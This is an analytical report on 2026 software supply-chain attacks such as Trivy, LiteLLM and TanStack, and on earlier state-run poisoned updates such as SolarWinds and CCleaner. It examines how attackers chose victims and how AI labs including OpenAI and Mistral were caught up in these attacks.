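Trivy is Aqua Security's free program for checking software for known weaknesses. Thousands of organisations use it, many of them inside build pipelines, where it can access their secrets. On 27 February 2026 an attacker stole credentials from Trivy's own pipeline through the same unsafe type of workflow that had leaked the SpotBugs token. The maintainers revoked the credentials they knew about on 1 March but missed at least one. According to CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), a token that was still valid was used on 19 March, when the attackers released a version of Trivy that copied secrets from the runner and then ran its scan as usual.

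Over the next eight days the attackers poisoned tools from three more suppliers. Wiz's *Tracking TeamPCP* and Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns* give the same dates.

| Date | Tool | Likely way in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Trivy | A token that survived the clean-up of 1 March |
| 23 March | Code-checking tools from Checkmarx, including KICS | Credentials stolen through Trivy |
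| 24 March | LiteLLM, which connects programs to more than 100 AI models | A publishing token that Trivy could read |
| 27 March | Telnyx's toolkit for Python programmers | Credentials stolen through LiteLLM |

The last link rests on an account by Pluto Security, a security vendor. The link from Trivy to LiteLLM is better supported. LiteLLM ran Trivy in a build environment that also held its token for PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. LiteLLM and Python's packaging authority, in an advisory, both trace the malicious releases to Trivy. But CloudSEK points out that nobody has published records of the job that leaked the token or the PyPI login that used it.

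Accounts also differ on how long the malicious LiteLLM releases were available. According to Qualysec, LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from the first upload to quarantine. PyPI controlled the downloads, so its figure is probably more accurate.

It isn't clear that anyone set out to attack Trivy specifically. CloudSEK suggests that the discovery may have been opportunistic, because a bot that scans GitHub for vulnerable projects was active there on 28 February. But the bot's behaviour is weak evidence about the thief, because McCarthy's tracker, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac.me, 2026), attributes the theft to a different account and dates it a day earlier.

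### A harvest that was hard to sort

In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 stolen files. It linked 2,488 companies' web domains to 118,829 sets of data copied from runners. CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 organisations in parallel research, though The Hacker News (2026) cautions that its totals are not a count of victims. A single company could account for many files, because each build job that ran the malicious code could produce one.

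CloudSEK identified the owners mainly from machine names and programmers' email domains. GitGuardian (2026) notes that many of the files contain neither, and so can't be matched to anyone. The Codecov attacker could identify owners more easily, because each set of stolen variables came with the address of its repository.

Someone holding an unlabelled key can often find out whose it is by trying it, and the attackers did this almost immediately. Wiz saw them using a free program called TruffleHog to test stolen keys on 19 March, within hours of the malicious Trivy release. In some cases they were exploring a victim's cloud account about a day after the theft. They made little effort to hide, and gave what they created names such as "massive-exfil". Trivy's maintainers had removed the malicious release within hours, so the keys would soon lose their value and the attackers had little to gain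 from stealth.

All this is good evidence that attackers used the stolen secrets, but little evidence of how they chose victims. According to McCarthy's tracker, the security company Kudelski investigated a case in which the intruder tested a key, searched all 29 of Amazon's cloud regions and scanned 24 storage areas. The key would have let them create lasting access, but they didn't. They may have decided the company wasn't worth more work, which would be rare evidence of an attacker rejecting a victim, or they may have planned to come back.

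At the European Commission, the attacker took much more. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, found that the attacker obtained a cloud key through Trivy on 19 March and began looking for more secrets the same day. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts on 24 March. Four days later, the extortion group ShinyHunters published 340 gigabytes of data from the cloud account, relating to as many as 71 clients of the Commission's web-hosting service. In April, it was still unknown whether ShinyHunters had been given access to the account or had only handled the extortion, according to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026).

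The Commission is a prominent victim, but its key was stolen in the same mass theft as everyone else's, and the attacker tested it in the same way. Somebody may have recognised the Commission's name only after getting in.

### The extortion partners

TeamPCP's most public partnership was with Vect, which supplies other criminals with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Vect announced on BreachForums, a site where criminals trade stolen data, that the two groups would exploit the companies affected by the March attacks (Check Point Research, 2026). Sophos dates the partnership to late March, while Cyber Security News (2026) reproduces an announcement from 16 April. Vect also promised to let every registered member of the forum, roughly 300,000 people, use its ransomware.

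According to Dataminr, the stated intention was to attack every affected organisation, which, taken literally, would mean not selecting victims at all. Far fewer attacks are known. Vect's website labelled two victims as coming from the LiteLLM and Trivy campaign, and Sophos reports at least one verified attack in which Vect's ransomware followed the use of TeamPCP's credentials.

Vect may simply have been incompetent. Researchers found that its ransomware permanently destroyed any file larger than 128 kilobytes, which gives victims little reason to pay. TeamPCP later said that it had never used Vect's software, only its own. The security company Vectra AI told Cyber Security News that the partnership lets Vect pick victims from an existing inventory. That reasonably describes what Vect could do, but a list of two victims isn't enough to show that it did.

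TeamPCP also said that it was working with the extortion group Lapsus$ over the Checkmarx breach. Pluto Security reports that stolen credentials reached ShinyHunters, who used them to copy more than 300 private repositories from the network-equipment maker Cisco. SANS Internet Storm Center also connects the theft of Cisco's code to Trivy. Cisco would be an obvious choice for a buyer who wanted a rich company or a government supplier, but the buyer may have tried hundreds of other keys first.

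KrebsOnSecurity found members of several criminal groups, including FulcrumSec, on a chat server that TeamPCP used daily, so some secrets could have been passed on as favours rather than sold. TeamPCP's alleged leader said in a July interview that a year earlier he had needed help making money from some GitHub credentials, and had offered access for sale. He claimed to have earned only about $20,000 from the group and to have stopped in March, before the LiteLLM attack. As a suspect, he has good reason to understate his earnings and his involvement. Still, low earnings would fit the pattern Uren described, in which people who are good at breaking in struggle to make money from their access.

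In May, after the source code of a self-spreading program it used appeared online, TeamPCP offered $1,000 to whoever carried out the largest attack with it. The rules scored entrants by how many times their poisoned packages were downloaded, which rewarded reaching many victims regardless of who they were. But Dataminr reported that TeamPCP also planned to buy "all meaningful access" that entrants obtained, which would require someone to decide which access was meaningful.

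### How TanStack's malicious packages carried valid proof of origin

TanStack is a collection of free tools for JavaScript programmers. On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages, 84 in total. The attack was part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) attributes to TeamPCP.

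Every version came with valid proof that TanStack's own pipeline had produced it. TanStack used a newer system that avoids a long-lived publishing key. The npm registry trusted a particular release workflow in TanStack's repository. When that workflow ran, GitHub could issue the job a short-lived token confirming its identity, and npm accepted packages from whoever presented the token. The system also produced a signed record of the package's origin, called a provenance attestation.

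The attacker got hold of the token from inside the job. Rapid7 gives the three weaknesses involved, which worked together like this:

1. A workflow ran code from an outsider's proposed change with more access than it should have had.
2. That code placed malicious files in a cache, a store of files that the project's jobs reuse to save time.
3. The release job later loaded the files, which copied the identity token from the runner's memory and used it to publish.

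Strobes explains that the workflow skipped TanStack's own publishing step because the tests had failed, but the malicious code sent its packages to npm before the job ended.

According to McCarthy's tracker, the attestations were genuine, not forged as is commonly claimed, and they correctly named the pipeline that had produced the packages. Like the intruder who got Red Hat to sign tampered software, the attackers didn't need to steal a long-lived key or break any cryptography. A customer who checked the attestation would have had no reason to reject the package.

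The campaign's victims included two OpenAI employees (Paganini, 2026, *FBI*) and Grafana Labs, one of the companies that had replaced their signing keys after the CircleCI breach.

### Grafana: four days from theft to ransom demand

Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) gives an unusually complete timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since previous event |
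|---|---|---|
| 11 May, 19:21 | Malicious code runs on Grafana's runners and leaks credentials | |
| 14 May, 07:21 | An intruder makes the first malicious change using a leaked credential | 60 hours |
| 14 May, 13:28 | The intruder starts copying repositories | 6 hours |
| 15 May, 20:57 | An extortionist publishes a ransom demand | 31 hours |
| 16 May, 08:30 | Grafana's security team learns of the demand | 12 hours |

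The code ran at Grafana about a minute after TanStack's first malicious release, which suggests that a build job fetched it automatically. Grafana replaced the credentials it believed had leaked but missed one, which the intruder used to copy all of the company's repositories. Most of Grafana's code is public, but the private repositories held internal tools and some business contacts. Grafana refused to pay, and the security company Mandiant found no evidence of tampering with the code supplied to users.

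Grafana's timeline lists the "Shai Hulud threat actors" who stole the credentials separately from the "data extortion threat actor" who demanded money. It describes the missed credential as "leaked from Shai Hulud attackers", which suggests that one group passed the credential to another before anyone copied the code. However, the review's summary attributes both the copying and the demand to a single "bad actor". These accounts could both be true if one group stole the credential and another copied the code and demanded money, but Grafana doesn't name the extortionist or say how it told the groups apart.

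The 60-hour pause could mean that one group handed the credential to another, since in March the attackers had begun testing keys within hours. It could also mean that a single group had a large backlog. The timeline dates the start of the intrusion from a malicious change, so someone could have tested the credential earlier.

Grafana may have become a victim mainly because it missed a credential that needed replacing. If most other companies had replaced theirs within 60 hours, an extortionist on 14 May would have had few targets left and no need to rank them by wealth. To find out whether anyone chose Grafana over other companies, we'd need to know how many of those companies' credentials still worked that morning and what the intruder did with them. Inside Grafana, the intruder wasn't selective at all, unlike the attacker of 2022, who copied only some of the private repositories they had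 listed.

### GhostAction and wfx-loot

In two campaigns in autumn 2026, the attackers showed even less sign of choosing whose secrets they took. GhostAction first appeared in September 2025, when it stole 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories. It returned a year later, and GitGuardian found that the attacker had added a malicious workflow, disguised as a security check, to 772 public repositories between 31 August and 30 September 2026.

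The October wave was far larger. By 9 October, Socket had found more than 500 accounts that had added the workflow to tens of thousands of repositories in two days, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026). The title of Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) gives a much lower figure. These are counts of where the attacker planted the workflow, so the number of repositories that lost secrets may be much lower.

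The attacker probably got into the accounts with tokens from infostealer logs, collections of passwords and keys that malware has copied from people's computers. A program then read each repository's workflows to find the names of its secrets, and requested those secrets by name. Because a program adapted the code to each victim, the adaptation isn't evidence that anyone chose the victims. Through one programmer's account, the attacker added its workflow to 318 repositories in 16 minutes, or about one every three seconds.

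The second campaign, wfx-loot, began on 10 November and was the attack mentioned earlier, in which malicious code ran in about 3% of 61,764 repositories. Zorz reports that 10,431 of the proposals went to repositories that the hijacked account didn't own but could write to. The attacker appears to have used whatever access each token gave.

But the attacker also tried to keep that access. The code created long-lived keys in victims' Amazon accounts and changed settings in Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds so that the attacker could get back in even after the owner had replaced every secret. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, this raises the persistence of the stolen access. Persistence is less useful to an attacker who only wants to grab data and leave than to one who plans to sort the victims later, or to sell access to a buyer who would.

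These campaigns are recent, and the main reports came out within days of the thefts, too early to describe many follow-on attacks. The closest example so far is the overlap between GhostAction and wfx-loot. Accounts hijacked in GhostAction were more likely than others to be compromised in wfx-loot too. In over 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attacker inserted code into the workflow that the GhostAction attacker had added. The security company Aikido, which discovered wfx-loot, thinks different people were responsible for the two campaigns. One may have got tokens from the other, or both may have used the same infostealer logs.

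### The LiteLLM key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM suffered a second attack in October, which began with the company's own mistake. On 27 May a programmer published a configuration file containing the master key to a system the company used to run AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the company quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it.

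Somebody used the key on 10 October, four and a half months later. The agent system held a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full access to every repository. Within minutes of that evening's first malicious job, the attacker also tried to collect two engineers' tokens. On 21 October they published a malicious version of LiteLLM, which stole credentials and installed a backdoor. PyPI quarantined it after an hour and 43 minutes.

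The delay may have been deliberate. A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in the company's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker used one engineer's token to start it and another's to approve it. If the attacker was waiting for such an opening, this is a good example of holding a capability until the stakes rise, but the attacker might equally have spent the time preparing.

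LiteLLM doesn't know who was responsible, and the key wasn't among the secrets stolen in March. The attacker could have found it through an automated search of public code, with no prior interest in LiteLLM. The eleven days of access suggest that the attacker then took a more deliberate interest, probably in the product's many users, whose systems often hold keys for AI services.

### Has selection disappeared, or moved to the buyer?

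The thieves of 2026 cared less about whose secrets they took than the attacker who went after Coinbase did. One explanation is that attackers are ceasing to select victims at all. If software can test every stolen key and AI can sort through whatever the working keys open, an extortionist may as well attack anyone who hasn't replaced a key. The other explanation is that somebody else now chooses the victims for the thieves.

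The evidence that TeamPCP handed stolen secrets to other groups is fairly good. It includes the public partnerships, the attack that Sophos verified and the wording of Grafana's timeline. The evidence that those groups then chose their victims carefully is much weaker. Vect's declared plan suggests the opposite, and the small number of known victims could result from poor software, replaced keys or companies that paid quietly.

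Researchers could test this with the archive that Hudson Rock analysed, which lists many of the organisations that attackers could have pursued. They had no such list for Codecov. They could compare the organisations that received ransom demands with the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the organisations with working keys had annual revenue above $1 billion, and that extortionists attacked 20 organisations. If the extortionists chose at random, about two of the 20 would be that large, and the chance of six or more would be about 1%. Finding six would therefore be good evidence that somebody was selecting for size.

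The comparison would have to leave out organisations that replaced their keys before anyone could use them. Otherwise, victims who were attacked because they hadn't replaced their keys in time could appear to have been chosen for their value. Extortion groups' websites also tend to omit victims who pay. Large companies may be easier to identify in the archive, which would make them look more common among the organisations whose secrets were stolen than they were.

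Prices would be more direct evidence of whether buyers choose victims when they buy stolen keys. A buyer who is choosing would pay more for a bank's key than for a hobbyist's, instead of the same price for every working key. Messages between thieves and extortionists might also show this, and the Australian prosecutions could make some of those messages public.

The way attackers pick victims may also change over time. The FBI expects TeamPCP's affiliates to use the stolen credentials long after the thefts, and Hudson Rock warned in August that the data could spread to more criminals. Many of the keys would no longer work for someone who obtained the archive later, but that person could still take their time searching the files for one particular company.

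## How state attackers filtered the victims of poisoned software updates

Nobody has firmly and publicly attributed the Codecov or tj-actions attacks to a government. The best record of how state services choose victims from a mass compromise comes from poisoned software updates, in which an attacker hides a backdoor in a program and the publisher unknowingly sends it to customers. At SolarWinds and 3CX, the attackers corrupted the publisher's build system to do this. They could then reach thousands of customers' computers and had to decide which ones to use.

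### CCleaner: a target list on the attackers' server

In 2017 attackers hid a backdoor in CCleaner, a free program that tidies up Windows computers. Avast, the security company that owned CCleaner's developer, gives the figures in *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident*. About 2.27 million computers had the poisoned version, and 1,646,536 of them contacted the attackers' server, which sent a second piece of malware to 40 of those.

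Each infected computer sent the server its name, network address, installed software and domain. A domain is a group of computers that an organisation manages centrally, and its name often includes the organisation's name. Cisco's security research team, Talos, examined files from the server and found that it checked each computer against lists of domains, network addresses and machine names. Only computers that matched could receive the second stage.

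The companies listed included Google, Microsoft, Intel, Samsung, Sony and VMware, according to The Hacker News (2017). Cisco, whose Talos group was investigating the attack, was also on the list.

The list of targets changed while the server was running. The two organisations with the most computers infected by the second stage were not on the list when the server was taken down. Avast thinks the attackers removed them once the malware had arrived. Judging by the logs, the attackers also seem to have looked through the computers reporting to them for companies they hadn't chosen in advance, including internet providers and web hosts.

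The operator logged in to the server 83 times. The server's database crashed in September, probably because the reports had filled the disk. Talos could identify only 20 victims from the four days of records left after the crash. Avast later found a backup and identified the other 20, though 40 hours of records are still missing.

It isn't clear what the attackers did with the 40 computers. Avast pointed out that delivering malware to one computer doesn't mean the company's whole network was compromised. Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* describes a tool for remote control and recording keystrokes that Avast found on the developer's network. Avast believes the attackers meant to install this tool on customers' computers next, but found no customer who had received it.

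The CCleaner filter is the best documented, but the evidence that a state was behind it is weaker than in the other cases. Talos confirmed that some of the code overlapped with malware from Group 72, a hacking group that researchers have linked to China, but called this "by no means proof". The server's clock was set to Chinese time, which anyone could have faked. Avast estimated from the login times that the operator was probably in a time zone several hours west of China.

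### SolarWinds: 18,000 customers and about 100 victims

Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds customers downloaded backdoored versions of Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. In January 2021, four US agencies reported in CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021) that about 18,000 customers were affected, but that far fewer had suffered follow-on activity. The agencies judged that the attacker was probably Russian and was gathering intelligence. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021) put the number of victims at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as of 17 February.

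SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* gives a slightly lower estimate of fewer than 100 customers hacked through the backdoor. It also explains that the 18,000 figure counts downloads. Some of those customers never installed the program, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact the attackers. The government's count may include victims that the attackers reached by another route, since CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* mentions that investigators were looking into several other routes.

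*SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) describes how the backdoor identified its victims. It stayed inactive for about two weeks, then checked the computer's domain. It stopped if the computer didn't belong to one, or if the domain's name was on a short list that probably covered SolarWinds' own test systems. Otherwise it sent the domain name to the attackers, hidden in what looked like ordinary requests for an internet address.

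Depending on the attackers' reply, the backdoor would keep waiting, become active and accept detailed commands, or shut itself down for good. Eckels and colleagues suggest that the attackers chose shutdown for victims that didn't interest them or that they had finished with. Most customers' copies kept waiting. Netresec's *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* estimates that 99.5% never became active, which would leave about 90 of 18,000. That agrees well with SolarWinds' figure, but the two estimates aren't independent because both rely on records of the same kind of internet request.

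Those records also show what looks like a mistake. By 22 May 2020 a computer had reported that it belonged to a domain called "WincoreWindows.local", and four days later its backdoor had moved to the active stage. Wincore makes windows and doors in West Virginia. In June the attackers activated another copy, on a domain called "wctc.msft", three days after it first reported. Netresec suggests that they were looking for Microsoft and picked the wrong company first. Nobody outside the operation can confirm this, but a Russian intelligence service had no other obvious reason to target a window maker. The apparent mistake is also unusually direct evidence that somebody was choosing victims by name.

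Netresec's incomplete list also includes security companies such as Qualys, Fidelis and Palo Alto Networks, as well as Cisco and a county government in Arizona. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser, said at the White House briefing that many of the companies attacked were technology firms whose products could help the attackers break into others. According to Packet Storm's *Another Supply Chain Attack Discovered During 3CX Investigation*, Charles Carmakal of Mandiant similarly said the group had been "poking around" in victims' source code and build systems.

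The attackers were careful not to lose the backdoor. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) estimates that they spent about a month selecting victims and preparing separate tools for each. On a chosen computer, they started the second-stage malware indirectly, so that a defender who found it wouldn't trace it back to Orion. They also removed their code from SolarWinds' build system in June, perhaps because they had enough interesting targets by then. Axelrod and Iliev's model predicts this kind of caution when the stakes are high, since every extra victim put the attackers' access to the others at risk.

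### 3CX: looking for cryptocurrency companies

3CX makes business telephone software and has more than 600,000 customers. In March 2023 attackers poisoned its desktop program, and the company's chief executive thought hundreds of thousands of customers had probably downloaded the bad version, according to CRN's *‘First’ Cyberattack Of Its Kind*.

In the 3CX attack, the first malware to run on customers' computers collected system details and browser history. Kaspersky's *Not just an infostealer* reports that the attackers then installed a full backdoor, Gopuram, on fewer than ten of the machines in the company's data. Poisoned copies of 3CX were most common in Brazil, Germany, Italy and France, but the attackers showed a specific interest in cryptocurrency companies. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reports that they were also interested in the defence industry.

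Kaspersky attributes the attack to Lazarus, a North Korean group, with medium to high confidence. This is partly because Kaspersky had found Gopuram alongside another Lazarus tool at a cryptocurrency company three years earlier. Mandiant also blamed North Korea, and investigators have attributed the later attack on the JavaScript library Axios to North Korea too.

Nobody has published the rule the attackers used to choose their victims. The malware collected browser history, so they may have used that. It would be a good way to identify employees of a cryptocurrency company, who probably visit its internal pages every day, and it would work even if a computer's name didn't reveal the employer.

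The attackers had little time to choose victims, because several security companies exposed the operation on 29 March, within weeks of the poisoned version's release. In *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*, Zetter found no evidence that the attackers had stolen any cryptocurrency by then. With another month, they might have pursued many more companies.

3CX was itself the victim of an earlier poisoned program. One of its employees had installed X_Trader, a discontinued tool for trading futures, on a home computer. Only 97 people downloaded the poisoned version, and at least four organisations besides 3CX installed it, two in energy and two in financial trading. The attackers may have been after traders' money and then noticed that 3CX made software for 600,000 businesses.

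### Notepad++: choosing who gets the bad update

In the attack on Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers, the attackers seem to have chosen their victims before infecting anyone. They broke into a server at Hostinger, the company that hosted the editor's website. Hostinger says that they searched the server specifically for the Notepad++ domain and that it found no sign of interest in its other customers there. The attackers lost access to the server on 2 September 2025, but until 2 December they still had a stolen credential that could have let them redirect some update requests to their own servers.

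Most Notepad++ users kept getting clean updates. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) reports about a dozen attacked machines between July and October 2025. They belonged to a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, an IT company in Vietnam, and individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia.

Some of the malicious updates sent back details of the computer, as CCleaner's had, but they installed more malware in the same run without waiting for a reply. The attackers must therefore have chosen their victims earlier, when the editor requested an update. At that point they could see little more than the computer's network address, which often reveals the country and sometimes the organisation. Nobody has published the rule they used to choose.

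Rapid7 attributed the Notepad++ attack to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese state-sponsored group known for spying in Southeast Asia, according to Help Net Security's *Notepad++ supply chain attack*. The victims in the Philippines and Vietnam fit that focus, but those in El Salvador don't. OffSeq's *Nation-State Actors Exploit Notepad++ Supply Chain* also describes victims in the United States and Europe, so a count of a dozen victims is probably too low.

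### The four cases compared

| Attack | Reached | Pursued | Ratio | Sign used | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCleaner | 1,646,536 computers that reported in | 40 computers | 1 in 41,000 | Domain, network address or machine name | Stealing technology |
| SolarWinds | Up to 18,000 customers | About 100 companies and nine US agencies | 1 in 165 | Domain name | Spying |
| 3CX | Probably hundreds of thousands of customers | Fewer than ten computers in Kaspersky's data | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps browser history | Stealing cryptocurrency |
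| Notepad++ | Unknown | About a dozen computers in Kaspersky's data | Unknown | Unknown, probably network address | Spying |

The two ratios differ partly because one counts computers and the other organisations. CCleaner's users were also mostly ordinary consumers, whereas almost anyone who paid for Orion had a network worth monitoring, so a larger share of Orion customers would interest a spy.

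The last two rows have no ratio because Kaspersky sees only computers that run its own products. Dividing the handful of victims it found by all of 3CX's customers would make the attackers look far more selective than the evidence supports.

### How filtering differs from sorting stolen secrets

Both methods identify victims largely by reading names. The SolarWinds attackers used the domain name to work out whose computer they had reached, much as the Codecov attacker used the repository's address to work out whose secrets had arrived.

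A backdoor on an office computer can stay in place for months, so attackers can choose their victims first and steal later. A build runner usually disappears when its job ends, so malicious code on it has to copy the secrets immediately. A SolarWinds customer whose backdoor never became active had therefore probably given away little more than its domain name and a list of its security software, but a Codecov customer had lost its secrets even if the attacker never looked at them.

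Filtering also exposes the attacker to more risk than reading through a stolen file does. The backdoor has to stay on thousands of customers' computers and keep contacting a server while the attacker chooses targets, and any of those customers might notice it.

The details that state attackers used to identify victims would often be no help on a build platform. A runner hosted by GitHub normally doesn't belong to any company's domain, so the SolarWinds backdoor would have shut down there. The runner's network address identifies the cloud provider, not the customer. The repository's name works much better, and the malicious code in tj-actions checked for it when it was aimed at Coinbase. The CCleaner attackers filtered victims in much the same way, but the tj-actions code had only one target on its list. State attackers could filter by repository name just as easily.

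Filtering also tends to leave better evidence. Investigators obtained the CCleaner server with its lists still on it, and outsiders had logged many of the requests from SolarWinds' customers. If the Codecov attacker kept a similar list, no investigator is known to have seen the computer that held it.

### Are state attackers usually this careful?

Four cases are too few to show that state attackers habitually filter their victims, particularly when the culprit in one is uncertain and another ended within weeks. The four also include only attacks that were discovered. An attacker who activates five backdoors is less likely to be caught than one who activates 100, so the most selective operations may still be unknown. But security companies have more reason to write long reports about a clever filter than about a clumsy attack without one, which would make filtering look more common than it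 is.

The choice of victims also affects how likely an attack is to be discovered. One of the victims the SolarWinds attackers pursued was FireEye, a security company, which exposed the attack. Like npm in 2022, FireEye was unusually well placed to catch its attackers.

NotPetya is the clearest counterexample to this kind of filtering. In June 2017, a few weeks before the CCleaner attack, the malware entered companies through the update system of M.E.Doc, a tax program widely used in Ukraine. It then spread between computers by itself, made their data unusable, and reached multinational companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It caused billions of dollars in damage. In February 2018 the US and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack.

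The attackers who put a backdoor in M.E.Doc, a program that businesses in Ukraine used, could have been more selective. The security company ESET found that the backdoor collected each Ukrainian company's official ID number, which identifies a victim better than a domain name does. But the attackers' apparent aim was to disrupt Ukraine, and more victims meant more disruption. They selected victims mainly by choosing M.E.Doc, and they don't seem to have cared much who else was connected to the businesses that used it.

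The difference probably comes from the attackers' purpose. A spy loses access when the operation is discovered, while a saboteur who plans to strike once has much less to protect. The same access can be used for spying or sabotage. Neuberger warned that the SolarWinds compromise was large enough to become disruptive, and in February 2021 the government had not ruled out that the attackers had altered or deleted data.

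## Frontier labs caught so far: chosen or swept up?

Investigators could partly reconstruct how the SolarWinds and CCleaner attackers filtered their victims. No comparable record exists for the AI companies caught in the 2026 attacks, so the evidence has to come from what happened to each company's secrets after the theft. Of the four incidents in the table, two hit OpenAI, one hit the French AI developer Mistral, and one hit Mercor, which supplies training data to several labs.

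| Incident | Exposed | Stolen | Used | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through the Axios library (March) | Possibly a Mac signing certificate | Probably nothing | No sign of it | No evidence |
| OpenAI, through TanStack (May) | Credentials and signing certificates | Some credentials | No sign of it after the theft | No evidence |
| Mistral, through TanStack (May) | Credentials on a developer's computer | Publishing access and apparently some code | Yes, to publish poisoned packages | Perhaps, when thieves advertised its code |
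| Mercor, through LiteLLM (March) | Credentials | Credentials, then data | Yes, to enter its systems | Perhaps, after the theft |

### A poisoned library in OpenAI's signing job

Axios is a free JavaScript library for sending web requests, typically downloaded more than 100 million times a week. On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, date the attack to between 00:21 and 03:20 UTC. Installing either version also installed a second package, which put a backdoor on the computer.

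One of the machines that ran the poisoned library was signing OpenAI's Mac apps. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), that machine's GitHub workflow had access to a signing certificate and to credentials for notarization, Apple's check on software before its release. OpenAI used the certificate and credentials for the ChatGPT desktop app, its coding tool Codex and its browser, Atlas.

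OpenAI concluded that the attacker probably didn't get the certificate, based mainly on when the malicious code ran, when the job received the certificate, and the order of the job's steps. It didn't publish the sequence, but presumably the code ran before the certificate arrived. The attacker could still have stolen the certificate afterwards, because the Axios backdoor could stay on a computer and contact its server every minute for instructions. For the certificate to stay safe, the backdoor would also have had to fail, or receive no useful instruction, before the job ended. This may be among the "other mitigating factors" that OpenAI mentioned but didn't list.

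The company blamed two settings in the workflow. The workflow referenced an action by a movable tag instead of a commit hash, and it had no minimum release age, a setting that makes a package manager refuse very new versions. The missing age limit probably mattered more, because the poisoned versions of Axios were available for about three hours and even a one-day minimum would have kept them out. Pinning the action would have helped only if the pinned version also fixed which Axios release it installed.

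OpenAI treated the certificate as compromised anyway. It gave Mac users until 8 May to update their OpenAI programs before it revoked the certificate. In the meantime, it blocked new notarizations with that certificate and found nothing unexpected among the earlier ones. That review was a better check than HashiCorp could make in 2021, because Macs by default block new programs that Apple hasn't notarized.

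### What the Axios attackers wanted

Larsen and colleagues at Google attribute the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea and active since at least 2018. The backdoor was an updated version of one the group had used before, and someone had connected to the backdoor's server through a VPN node the group had also used. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told The Hacker News (2026) that North Korean hackers had historically used such attacks to steal cryptocurrency.

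That suggests what the group wanted, but not which victims it was targeting. The backdoor reported each computer's name, its user's name and the programs running on it, so the operators could have infected everyone first and picked victims afterwards, as the 3CX attackers did. A temporary build machine would have been a poor candidate, because it might have been deleted before anyone read its report.

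Chance is an easier explanation than targeting for how OpenAI was caught. Its certificate could have been useful to a cryptocurrency thief, since malware disguised as ChatGPT might fool a lot of Mac users, but an attacker who wanted it would have been relying on OpenAI's signing job to run and fetch the newest Axios within three hours. Programmers and build jobs usually download Axios about 1.8 million times in three hours, though many of those requests would have been for older, clean versions.

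### Two employees' computers

The TanStack attack came on 11 May, three days after OpenAI's deadline for Mac users. The attackers compromised more than 170 packages that day, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. This time the malicious code ran on two OpenAI employees' computers rather than in a build job.

In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), OpenAI reported unauthorised access to a small number of internal repositories that the two employees could open. It confirmed that the attackers had taken "limited credential material" from them, but no other information or code. The attackers did use the employees' access to enter the repositories, but all the activity OpenAI saw matched what researchers had described the malware doing elsewhere. This suggests that the attackers hadn't chosen OpenAI, since the malware behaves the same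 way on every infected computer.

The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's iPhone, Mac, Windows and Android programs. OpenAI said the keys "were impacted" and that it was replacing them as a precaution. SecurityWeek refers to "the stolen certificates", but OpenAI did not confirm that they were among the credentials copied. Mac users had to update again by 12 June, five weeks after the first deadline.

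After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun phasing in a minimum release age for packages, stronger protection for its pipeline's secrets, and software that checks where new packages come from. The two computers hadn't yet received the settings that would have stopped the download. The age limit was probably the setting that mattered here, as in March. TanStack's malicious packages carried genuine proof that they came from TanStack's own pipeline, so a check on their origin might well have accepted them.

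OpenAI isolated the computers, ended the employees' sessions and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. It found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no later access by the attacker, but it published these findings on 13 May, only about two days after the attack. At Grafana, a victim of the same campaign, the intruder didn't make the first malicious change until the following morning.

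If OpenAI had replaced all its credentials by then, any later attempt to use the old ones would have failed. Several such attempts, made while other companies' working keys went unused, would be good evidence that someone was targeting OpenAI specifically. But companies rarely announce failed logins, so the lack of a known follow-on attack may reflect OpenAI's speed more than the attackers' level of interest.

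### Mistral: from worm to auction

Mistral was both a victim of the TanStack attack and a means of spreading it. According to Mistral (2026), an automated worm reached one developer's computer, and poisoned versions of the company's toolkits then appeared on npm and PyPI. Programmers use these toolkits to connect their software to Mistral's models.

The npm versions failed because they referred to a missing file, but the PyPI version collected credentials from any Linux computer where a program loaded it. It was available for roughly three hours on 12 May. Mistral's customers were therefore at risk from an attack that had begun with a different supplier.

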